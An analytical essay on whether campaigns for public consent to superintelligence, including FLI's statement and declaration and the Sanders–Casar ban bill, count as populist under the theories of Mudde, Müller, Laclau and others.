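# Are demands for public consent to superintelligence populist?

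## What are campaigners asking for when they demand public consent to superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but many leading AI companies have said they want to build it within about a decade. Since October 2025, a loose alliance of scientists, clergy, trade unionists, broadcasters and politicians has argued that nobody should build it until the public agrees and other conditions are met. Critics and some supporters call the demand for public consent populist, a word political theorists mostly reserve for politics that sets a pure people against a corrupt elite. Judging whether the word fits requires knowing what the campaigners want from the public, and their main documents differ on this.

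People who think superintelligence needs public consent tend to give two reasons. The first is that it could harm everyone, including the many people who never agreed to the risk. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security and possibly human extinction. The second reason is that a private company has no right to make a change this large, even if the superintelligence turned out to be harmless.

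The complaint about authority is older than the current campaign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, for at least six months. Its signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The passage reappears in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. Even if experts solved the safety problem, which would satisfy someone worried only about danger, someone worried about authority would still expect to be asked.

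### The statement and the declaration

FLI launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should not be lifted before scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". These conditions roughly correspond to the two reasons above, danger and authority.

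In that sentence, the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so each is necessary. The signatories do not say that meeting both would be enough to lift it. The public therefore gets little more than a veto. It could keep the prohibition in place despite a scientific consensus, but even a large majority in favour of superintelligence could not lift it while scientists remained divided.

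"Buy-in" is also an odd word for a democratic demand. It comes from management, where it often means getting staff to accept a plan that somebody else has drawn up, and it is arguably weaker than consent. The stronger word does appear in FLI's launch release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, where the complaint is that companies press ahead without "broad public consent". (FLI's website dates this release 27 March 2026, but it belongs to the October 2025 launch. A post that the Future of Life Institute reprinted in its newsletter already put the signatures above 15,000 on 22 October 2025.)

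Prominent signatories interpret the sentence differently, so a signature is weak evidence of how much weight someone puts on public agreement. In the same release Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asks for the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future, which falls short of a veto. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, with little role for the public. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, puts the public at the centre, saying that no developer has asked humanity whether this is acceptable but that FLI has. FLI had commissioned or published a poll of Americans. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because of the risk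 that everyone dies or loses control of the future, which he wants to be very low before anyone builds superintelligence.

The list of signatories is broad. It includes Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates by FLI's count (among them the economist Daron Acemoğlu), and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Most of these people are very well connected, but they agree on little else, which makes it hard to read the statement as the programme of one party.

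Published counts of the statement's signatures differ. The statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website gives 134,015. FLI says it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review signatures, but these checks do not explain a gap of more than 60,000. The two figures may come from different months or count different things. The lower one is safer to cite because it appears with the statement itself and a note of what it includes. Neither figure could show that the second condition is met, because a petition records only the people who agree with it.

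A longer text, the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed on 4 March 2026. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a coalition of organisations wrote it over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The declaration is dated 26 to 28 January, when that meeting took place. It has 33 principles under five headings. They go well beyond superintelligence, covering chatbots for children, liability for developers, and legal personhood for AI systems, which the drafters reject. Signatories say only that they agree with the "spirit" of the principles.

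One principle in the declaration repeats the 2025 statement's demand almost word for word, including the phrase "strong public buy-in". But it requires a consensus that development *can* be done safely and controllably, while the statement requires a consensus that it *will* be. Scientists might well agree that a safe method exists but doubt that companies in a race would use it, which would meet the declaration's first condition but not the statement's. It is unclear whether the change was intentional.

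The declaration also states, under the principle "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions", that decisions about how AI transforms work, society and civic life "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". This widens the demand to cover ordinary automation as well as superintelligence, and to restrict governments as well as companies, so a president could not supply the missing consent by executive order. The declaration does not specify whether an ordinary act of a legislature would count as democratic support. Another principle limits the public itself by calling human control "non-negotiable", which seems to mean that no majority could rightly vote to give it up.

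The declaration has more organisational backing than the statement. Its backers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American trade union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen. Bannon and Rice also endorsed it, as did Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck.

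FLI published both texts, but Hardin does not say in either release who paid for the drafting or the workshops. FLI had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021. In February 2026 it launched a separate advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted both of the statement's conditions in a draft bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. On 3 September Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

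Sen. Bernie Sanders appeals to public consent in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, where he says that "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". But under the bill, no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary gives no condition under which anyone could, not even public buy-in or scientific consensus. When the two introduced the bill on 23 September, Sanders described the ban as permanent, according to the release republished as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

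No poll or popular vote could therefore lift the prohibition. Like other statutes, it would stay in force until Congress changed it, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. "Permanent" here means the law has no expiry date. If the public later wanted superintelligence, it would have to elect a Congress willing to repeal the law.

The bill's second part is temporary and does set conditions for ending. Companies would have to pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The House version defines advanced AI by the computing power used in training (at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the government would adjust each year). Sanders promised rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country". Lifting the pause would therefore depend on a regulator with scientific advisers,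 and voters would have no separate say.

The bill also covers more than the FLI statement, which concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that an engineer could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under that wording, a machine that only matched people in many fields would be illegal. The release of 23 September describes the ban more narrowly, as covering systems that exceed human performance across most domains, so the sponsors' descriptions differ slightly. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also drew attention to a ban on "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design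 biological weapons. Someone could sign the FLI statement and still think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but would not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

Others inside the industry did endorse it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

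The bill has not become law and has barely moved. It was referred to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee in the Senate as S. 5493 and to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee in the House as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate version was still in committee on 2 December 2026, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders had just called AI a national emergency in a floor speech, which had no legal force because only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act.

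The politics have nevertheless shifted in the bill's favour. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has asked her party to take up the ban on "day 1", and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. He will probably chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he could hold hearings, but a different committee received his bill. The larger obstacle is Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

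### A poll, a legislature or a referendum

If Congress made "strong public buy-in" the legal condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence, someone would have to decide what counted as buy-in. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a decision by elected legislatures, or a referendum, and the campaigners have appealed to all three at different times.

In his remark about asking humanity, Aguirre treats a poll as a way to get an answer from the public, or at least a refusal. Polls are cheap, and pollsters can repeat them as opinion changes. But polls aren't binding, their results can change with the wording of the question, and respondents may not have thought about the issue beforehand. A poll would also need a threshold for consent. "Strong" presumably means more than 51%, but how much more is unclear.

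The 2023 complaint about "unelected" tech leaders implies that elected ones should decide. Sanders takes this view in practice. In his Vermont newspaper column *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, he writes that these decisions "must be made by all Americans", and then offers as his response the data-centre bill he had introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so he would have all Americans decide through Congress. Yet he also says that campaign money and lobbying from the technology companies keep Congress from listening to the public. Anyone who believes that has some reason to doubt whether an act of Congress permitting superintelligence would express public consent.

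A referendum would bypass the lobbied legislature, but lobbying could still influence the vote. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, but states and towns vote on local questions, and in November 2026 many of them voted on data centres. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message". Landes gives lower figures, with about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot, and objects that these voters had electricity bills, noise and local infrastructure in mind. The objection seems right, because a vote against a nearby data centre is little evidence of how someone would vote on banning superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

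The three kinds of consent can conflict. If Congress licensed a superintelligence project that most poll respondents opposed, the public would have consented through its representatives but not in the polls. A narrow referendum win might satisfy someone who wants a vote but not someone who wants strong agreement. Poll results can also change within a month, while consent to building a superintelligence may be impossible to withdraw once somebody has built one.

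Neither FLI text specifies a percentage, a procedure or an electorate, and the bill avoids the problem by setting no condition to meet. It is also unclear who counts as the public. FLI published a poll of Americans, Sanders spoke of people throughout the world, and the statement's signatories, who include a former Irish president, did not specify whose buy-in they meant.

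## What do political theorists mean by populism?

In everyday speech, "populist" can mean popular, crowd-pleasing or hostile to the establishment. Politicians of every kind appeal to "the public" without saying who belongs to it, and they are sometimes called populist for that alone. Journalists have begun to write of "AI populism" when voters turn against AI. Political theorists use the word more narrowly, but they disagree about the details, so a campaign can be populist by one theorist's definition and not by another's.

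In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde (2004) describes two especially common everyday meanings of "populism". One is emotional, simplified talk aimed at people's gut feelings, or "the politics of the pub". The other is opportunism, such as cutting taxes just before an election. Mudde rejects both because researchers could not apply them consistently. There is no neutral way to tell an emotional appeal from a rational one, and every party campaigns on slogans. Whether a tax cut is sound policy or a bribe depends largely on who is judging it. He also thinks the existing words "demagogy" and "opportunism" describe these things better.

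The word's meaning also varies by region. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser point out that in Europe it often suggests hostility to immigrants, while in Latin America it suggests economic mismanagement and trading favours for votes. They add that few politicians call themselves populists. The United States is a partial exception, because Americans often use "populist" approvingly for an egalitarian left that defends Main Street against Wall Street. A German who calls the consent demand populist is therefore probably not praising it, but an American might be.

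### The people against the elite

Mudde defines populism as an ideology that divides society into two "homogeneous and antagonistic groups", the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. "General will" comes from Rousseau, and here it means a single will that belongs to the people as a whole. Political scientists call this definition ideational because it treats populism as a set of ideas, and most research on populist attitudes among voters now starts from it.

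Each part of this definition excludes something. "Homogeneous" means that the people are assumed to be alike in what matters, so a politician who promises to balance the interests of farmers and city-dwellers is not talking about the people in this sense. "Pure" and "corrupt" make the conflict a moral one. Mudde describes populism as "moralistic rather than programmatic", meaning that populists treat their opponents as evil rather than as people with different priorities, and so regard compromise as corrupting. A senator who wants to break up the banks because they have too much power opposes an elite, but she has not claimed that bankers are wicked or that everyone else agrees with her.

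On this definition, populism has two opposites. Elitists accept the same moral division but think the elite are the good side and should rule. Pluralists reject the division because they see society as a collection of groups and individuals with different and often incompatible wishes. So someone who accepts that decent people disagree about superintelligence is not a populist in Mudde's sense, however much they dislike the companies building it.

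Mudde calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology because it contains few ideas of its own. Unlike socialism, populism implies almost nothing about property or taxation, so people can combine it with socialism, nationalism or environmentalism. This helps the definition fit very different cases, and Mudde applies it to Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party in Austria, the early Green parties and Tony Blair's New Labour. In one dispute he describes, both sides used populist rhetoric. The Countryside Alliance accused Blair's government of being an alien elite that threatened the real English way of life, and the government presented itself as the champion of the people against upper-class privilege.

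Other cases fit less well. Pim Fortuyn, the Dutch politician whom many writers treat as a standard example, said that his lifestyle and some of his views were too progressive for his own supporters. Mudde concedes that even typical populists do not always use populist language. If so, a single speech can be enough to tell whether the speech itself is populist, but may not be enough to tell whether the speaker is a populist.

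Political theorists also disagree about whether populism should be called an ideology. Schroeder (2020) argues in *The dangerous myth of populism as a thin ideology* that it is at best an open question whether populism meets the criteria. In a later lecture, *Populism in Europe*, Mudde keeps the word because he thinks populism is more than a tool politicians use when it suits them. The answer matters little for judging campaign texts, because a reader would look for the same claims about the people and the elite either way.

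### Who may speak for the people

In *What Is Populism?* (2016), the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller argues that criticizing elites is necessary for populism but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, nearly every American presidential candidate would be a populist, since they all run "against Washington". Populists must also be anti-pluralist, which for Müller means claiming that they alone represent the people.

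One of his examples is Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Turkish president, who answered his domestic critics with "We are the people. Who are you?" Erdoğan knew that his critics were Turks too. He was making the moral claim that they did not count as part of the real people, and no census could refute that. Elections cannot easily refute such a claim either, because populists who lose can always blame corrupt institutions or appeal to a silent majority. After losing the Hungarian election of 2002, Viktor Orbán said that "the nation cannot be in opposition".

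Müller argues that protesters who say "We are the 99 percent" admit that there is somebody else, whereas populists imply that they are the 100 percent and that anybody left over isn't properly one of the people. When Nigel Farage called the Brexit vote a "victory for real people", he implied that the 48% who voted the other way weren't real people.

Müller also uses ancient Rome to explain why defending ordinary people is not populism. The *plebs* were the common people, and the *populus* was the whole citizen body. Fighting for the plebs against the patricians was ordinary politics. Populism would have meant claiming that only the plebs were the Roman people, and that only one champion properly represented them. By analogy, a campaigner who says that workers will suffer most from AI is speaking for the plebs.

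Anti-pluralism isn't sufficient for populism either. Leninists and highly intolerant religious movements also deny that their opponents are legitimate, but Müller doesn't count them as populists because they don't think of the people as morally pure and always right.

Populists often demand referendums. According to Müller, they want the vote to ratify what the leader already claims to know about the true popular interest, not to find out what citizens think after an open discussion. He contrasts this with Rousseau's general will, which citizens form by actually taking part. His distinction suggests asking anyone who demands a vote on superintelligence whether they would accept losing it.

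The scholar Peter Levine notes that Müller's definition covers Trump, Orbán, Farage, Erdoğan and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, but not Jeremy Corbyn or Bernie Sanders, whose bill would ban superintelligence. Mudde, by contrast, lists Ralph Nader, who has endorsed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, among the third-party candidates who ran successful populist campaigns. Neither judgement was about AI, so neither settles whether what Sanders or Nader now says about it is populist. Still, the examples suggest that Müller's definition is harder to meet.

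Parties that behave better than their rhetoric are an awkward case for Müller. He accepts that populists have compromised, joined coalitions and moderated their claim to be the people's only representatives. But he insists that they still differ from other parties, noting that they like to call themselves a "front" or a "movement", since a party is by definition only a part. These names are fairly weak evidence, though, and a party that has governed alongside rivals for years has at least acted as though those rivals were legitimate.

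### Demands, leaders and styles

Other theorists define populism by how a movement forms, how a leader wins power or how a politician performs. Ernesto Laclau's *On Populist Reason* (2005) starts with unmet demands. Laclau imagines migrants who settle in shantytowns outside an industrial city and ask the local authorities for housing. If the authorities provide it, the matter ends there. If they don't, the migrants may notice that their neighbours have asked for water, schools or health care and got nothing either. These demands have little in common except that the same people have refused them, but that can be enough to unite them and to divide society into those who ask and those who refuse.

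One demand, or one name, then comes to stand for all the others. Laclau calls it an "empty signifier" because it has to lose most of its specific meaning before it can cover so many complaints. The political theorist McKean explains that Laclau was looking for "political logics rather than social contents", so his basic unit of analysis is the demand, not the group that makes it. On this view, a people forms only when its members join their demands together.

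Juan Perón's Argentina fits this account closely. During Perón's long exile, left-wing unionists and conservative nationalists could both demand his return while hoping it would bring quite different things. *Against populist reason* (Kouvelakis, 2021) traces the theory to Laclau's experience in Argentina and his time in a socialist current of the Peronist movement.

Laclau's definition fits many other movements, because almost any broad opposition has gathered separate grievances under one banner. In a shorter essay, *Populism*, he more or less accepts that his account makes populism synonymous with politics. By his definition, the broad alliance behind the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* would be at least partly populist whatever its members wrote about elites. Calling it populist may help explain how the alliance formed, but it wouldn't distinguish the alliance from most others.

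Kurt Weyland, who studies Latin American politics, defines populism by what leaders do. His 2001 definition, which *Is Populism a Political Strategy?* quotes and criticises, describes a strategy by which "a personalistic leader seeks or exercises government power" through direct support from large numbers of mostly unorganised followers, without a strong party or other institutions in between. In *Populism as a political strategy*, Weyland traces this approach to Max Weber's analysis of charismatic leadership.

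Weyland's definition has the advantage of leaving out economic policy. Latin American presidents have won power in this personal way and then either cut back the state, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru, or expanded it, as Chávez did. Weyland can call both populists. Geert Wilders's party in the Netherlands also fits the definition rather well. Müller reports that the party has two members, Wilders and a foundation whose only member is Wilders.

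Weyland's definition is a poor fit for a movement without a dominant leader, or for anything that is not trying to govern. The Future of Life Institute's statement is neither a leader nor a bid for office, so it could not be populist in Weyland's sense even if it accused AI executives of betraying the people. Sanders holds office, but he works through the Senate and with a party caucus. Weyland designed the definition to explain how presidents gain power and govern, and it gives no way to judge a text.

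Moffitt (2016), in *The Global Rise of Populism*, treats populism as a political style with three features: an appeal to "the people" against "the elite", "bad manners", and the performance of crisis, breakdown or threat. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2017), he uses "bad manners" to mean rejecting the conventions of political or even polite conversation. Beppe Grillo, the Italian comedian who built a party from his blog, fits this style easily. He held rallies called "V-Days", in which the V stood for an obscenity.

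In Populism Observer's *Interview 11 to Benjamin Moffitt* (2017), Moffitt explains why he abandoned the ideational definition. He thinks it is Eurocentric and makes populism an all-or-nothing category, and he points out that Michael Freeden, who developed the idea of thin ideologies, has rejected applying it to populism. The all-or-nothing objection is fair, and researchers working on measurement have since offered an answer.

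Moffitt's own features have drawbacks as a test of whether demands about AI are populist. A politician who politely told an audience that only his voters were real citizens would clearly be a populist by Müller's definition, but a doubtful one by Moffitt's. The crisis feature raises a bigger problem. Anyone who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone is describing a threat, and so is a seismologist who warns of an earthquake. If warnings counted towards populism, safety advocates would score highly even if they never mentioned the people or the elite.

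### Populism without an elite

The American political scientist William Riker used the word quite differently in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Econlib's *What Is Populism?* quotes his central formula, "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy". "Corporate" here means that the people act as one body. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* gives his second proposition, that the people are free when their wishes are law.

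Riker's definition of populism mentions neither an elite nor a moral conflict. Someone who admires bankers and politicians but wants a national online vote on every major question would be a populist by Riker's definition but not by Mudde's or Müller's. Riker contrasted populism with liberalism, by which he meant a democracy that does not treat the popular will as sacred. He argued that voting cannot reliably reveal the popular will, which bears on any plan to measure the public's view of superintelligence.

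Riker's sense is easy to confuse with the others because critics of the consent demand could have either in mind. One might object that the campaigners vilify AI companies, and another that they want to hand a technical decision to the masses. Both would probably call the demand "populist", but answering one objection would not answer the other.

### Does a text have to show every part?

Most of these definitions have several parts, and a speech can fit some parts but not others. It might, for example, attack technology billionaires in very strong terms but never suggest that the people are united. One option is to score the speech on each part and treat the total as its degree of populism. Many survey researchers have done something close to this with voters, asking about several populist attitudes and averaging the answers.

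Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, argue that averaging people's scores on the separate components of populism measures the wrong thing. Political scientists had been studying distrust of politicians for decades, under names such as cynicism and political trust. The concept of populist attitudes adds something new only if it refers to the combination of that distrust with particular beliefs about the people. If strong distrust can make up for a missing belief, as it can in an average, researchers are mostly measuring distrust again.

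They therefore call the parts non-compensatory, meaning a high score on one cannot offset a low score on another. They compare this to liberal democracy, where protecting minorities well does not make up for rigged elections.

Suppose two voters answer questions on three parts of populism, each scored from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented.

| | Anti-elitism | A unitary people | Popular rule | Average | Lowest score |
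| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter A | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Voter B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two voters have the same average, but Voter A loathes politicians and doesn't believe that ordinary people share values or interests, so A is hardly a populist on the ideational definition. Voter B holds all three beliefs fairly strongly. Using each voter's lowest score separates them, and so does requiring at least 5 on every part, which only B would meet. Wuttke and colleagues generally prefer the lowest score because it still allows for degrees of populism. This also answers much of Moffitt's complaint, since a researcher can require all the parts without sorting everyone into populists and non-populists.

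The choice matters with real data. Wuttke and colleagues used a German online survey of 13,563 people from August 2017, which asked about anti-elitism, the sovereignty of the people and whether ordinary people are alike. Many respondents were strongly anti-elitist but did not see the people as homogeneous. About 5% were in roughly the top quarter on all three attitudes. If the attitudes had been unrelated, about 1.6% would have been (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter), so the attitudes are somewhat related, but few respondents scored high on all three.

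The 5% counts respondents who held each belief more strongly than most of the others did, so it isn't the share of Germans who are populists in any absolute sense. Wuttke and colleagues call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The choice of questions also mattered. Among a few hundred Americans surveyed online, about 5.1% qualified on one set of questions and only 0.6% on another, which asked about a division between good and evil instead of about homogeneity.

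Averages and lowest scores also gave noticeably different rankings, even though both came from the same answers. The correlation between them, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.89 in the German survey, 0.64 in the American one with the questions about good and evil, and 0.39 in France with those same questions. Wuttke and colleagues then compared the scores with people's trust in parties, government and parliament. Averaged populism scores were clearly linked to distrust, but anti-elitism alone accounted for most of that link.

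*Neither a Trait nor Wildly Fluctuating*, a later study of how stable populist attitudes are, also places populism at the intersection of its parts. A drawback of this approach is that the number of populists found depends on how many parts are listed. Adding a part can only lower a person's lowest score or leave it unchanged, so a longer list can reduce the number of populists but never increase it. Researchers who think a high score on one part can partly make up for a low score on another could use a compromise such as the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. It gives Voter A about 4.1 and Voter B 6.

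Wuttke and colleagues say that their method also suits party strategies and styles of communication. But survey respondents are asked about every part of populism, while the writers of a short statement may leave out the people's unity because they had no reason to mention it. A text that lacks one part is not populist, but the omission is weak evidence about what its writers believe.

### The five-part test

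Together, Mudde's and Müller's definitions give five things to look for in a campaign's texts and speeches. Riker's definition overlaps with two of them.

| Part | What the text or speech must contain | Who requires it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-elitism | Opposition to a small group said to hold power it should not have | Mudde, Müller, Moffitt |
| Moral antagonism | A conflict between good people and bad people, not between interests or opinions | Mudde, Müller |
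| A unitary people | A people who share one set of interests or values | Mudde, Müller, Riker |
| Rule by the general will | The view that this people's single will should decide policy | Mudde, Riker |
| An exclusive claim to represent the people | The claim that one leader or movement alone speaks for the real people, so that opponents are illegitimate | Müller |

Müller comes close to the fourth part as well. He says populists usually claim there is one common good, which the people can see and want. But he thinks they derive it from an idea of who the real people are, and he doesn't require populists to want the people to decide anything. For Müller, an Italian who stayed at home watching Silvio Berlusconi's television channels and left governing to him was close to the ideal follower. Laclau's account involves a hostile divide and a people formed across it, but he is not in the table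 because he describes how these arise and doesn't require any particular belief. Weyland isn't either, because his account concerns a leader's route to power, which a text doesn't contain.

A text that has the first four parts is populist in the ideational sense. One that has only the third and fourth is populist in Riker's sense, even if it does not criticize elites. A text that has only anti-elitism is anti-elitist rather than populist. The fifth part makes the test stricter than Mudde's definition, so a text that fails only that part is still populist by his definition, and reporting only that it failed would be misleading.

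Emotional language, simple slogans and warnings of disaster are not part of the test. Neither is distrust of experts, because Mudde notes that populists can be quite friendly to technocracy (rule by experts) when it promises to get rid of politicians. Science-related populism, the view that ordinary people rather than academics should decide what is true, is a narrower idea that needs separate treatment.

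### The People's Party

The People's Party in the United States is a good historical case for trying the test, because its members called themselves Populists. It held its first national convention in Omaha on 4 July 1892. Its *Populist Party Platform* drew largely on earlier resolutions of the Farmers' Alliances, and Ignatius Donnelly, a Populist leader from Minnesota, wrote the preamble.

Donnelly's text is anti-elitist throughout. He wrote that a few people were stealing the fruits of the toil of millions, and that injustice had bred "two great classes", tramps and millionaires. The moral antagonism is just as plain. He described "a vast conspiracy against mankind" and accused both main parties of planning to sacrifice homes, lives and children "on the altar of mammon".

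It is less clear whether the platform describes a unitary people. The delegates wanted to return the government to the "plain people", called for "one united brotherhood" after the Civil War, and declared that rural and urban workers had the same interests and enemies. That sounds like a single people. But the preamble also calls the plain people a "class", which suggests that the delegates were speaking for only part of the nation, the plebs in Müller's terms.

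The delegates were fairly moderate about the general will. They equated the powers of government with the powers of the people and wanted the people to elect senators directly. They also commended the initiative and referendum, which let citizens propose laws and vote on them, but only in a supplementary resolution that they said was not part of the platform. They promised "wise and reasonable legislation", and they wanted strict civil-service rules so that a government running the railways would not gain too much power over its employees. This worry suggests that they thought the popular will could be wrong.

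The case is weakest on the exclusive claim to represent the people. The delegates spoke "in the name and on behalf of the people of this country" and dismissed the contest between Republicans and Democrats over tariffs as a "sham battle". But they also demanded a free ballot and a fair count in all elections, and they asked people of different views to help them save the republic before "we differ as to the conditions upon which it is to be administered". Since they expected legitimate disagreement after winning, they were not claiming that they alone represented the people.

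The platform easily passes two parts, passes the next two with some doubt, and probably fails the last. It is populist by Mudde's definition, though not strongly, and he reports the general view that the party was one of the "defining" populist movements. The party lacked the single leader with an unorganised following that Weyland looks for, since it grew out of well-organised farmers' associations. For Laclau, the platform would be close to a model case, because it joined demands about silver, railways, land and working hours against the same bankers and politicians.

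Müller concludes that the party was not populist. He argues that a sound theory may have to exclude some who called themselves populists, just as a sensible theory of socialism need not include the Nazis merely because they called themselves National Socialists. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Nazis took over a word that already had a meaning, whereas "Populist" entered American politics as the name for members of this party. Still, the word's meaning has changed greatly since then, partly because of scholars who judged the party harshly. In the 1950s and 1960s, liberal intellectuals began to describe populism as the anxious anger of people longing for a simpler world, and Victor Ferkiss even treated the party's followers as forerunners of an American fascism. Other historians disputed this.

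The dispute affects how to interpret the label today, particularly in the United States. An American supporter who proudly calls the demand for consent populist may mean only that it resembles the People's Party, and could be right even if the demand fails the modern test.

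## Do the campaigns set a good people against a bad elite?

Campaigners against superintelligence sometimes sound like the People's Party delegates of 1892, who accused a few rich men of robbing millions. Most of them oppose a small group that they think holds too much power, which meets the first part of the test, anti-elitism. Far fewer meet the second part, moral antagonism, by describing a conflict between good people and bad ones. Politicians come closer to this than campaign groups do, and it is almost absent from the two texts that FLI published for others to sign.

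### Illegitimate power and bad people

Two complaints about AI executives are easy to confuse. One is that a few companies hold power nobody granted them, which is a claim about legitimacy. The other is that the people running those companies are corrupt or don't care about ordinary people, which is a moral judgment of them. Both complaints are anti-elitist, but only the second can amount to moral antagonism.

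If every AI executive were honest, careful and generous, the objection that they only want money would no longer apply, but the objection that nobody elected them would still apply. Similarly, a republican can think the king is a decent man and still want to abolish the monarchy.

Calling a company reckless, or accusing it of breaking a promise, is moral criticism of something the company did and could stop doing. Opposition parties routinely say such things about governments. The criticism becomes moral antagonism when the speaker treats the conduct as evidence of the elite's character and contrasts the elite with a morally better people. Someone who condemns executives but claims no special virtue for the public meets only half of Mudde's definition of populism, which requires a pure people as well as a corrupt elite.

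### FLI's texts and press releases

The October 2025 statement is mildly anti-elitist, because its demand for public buy-in implies that AI companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence. But it contains no moral claim about anyone. In the note above it, the Future of Life Institute opens by granting that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and mentions AI companies once, to report their stated goal of building superintelligence.

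Individual signatories went further in the launch release. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom Hardin quotes, said that big technology companies want AI that will "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines "immoral", which condemns an act rather than a class of people. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, said that nobody should cast the debate as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists", because the challenge was common to all of humanity.

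The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is more hostile. It warns that a race to replace humans is concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". This is a claim about legitimacy, since good people can run an unaccountable institution. The next sentence is harder to classify: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." A small, powerful group with alien aims sounds like a populist's enemy. But some people do argue publicly for replacing humanity, and the declaration rejects their opinion without commenting on their character. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives, but only for those responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

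The release that announced the declaration is sharper. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, FLI's head, who said that AI companies were concentrating power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Aguirre's phrase is nearly the declaration's, but it replaces institutions with billionaires, which turns a complaint about organisations into one about particular people. He contrasted them with a movement of "ordinary Americans who are fighting for a human future", and so set a good people against a bad elite.

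Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies went further in the same release. He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The charge implies that the country's leaders have a hostile, perhaps hidden, purpose, which is close to the "vast conspiracy against mankind" in the Omaha platform. Toscano then asked them to change course, which suggests he thought they could be persuaded, though the request may have been a formality. Neither man's statement can be attributed to the whole coalition, because its members endorsed the declaration, not the press release.

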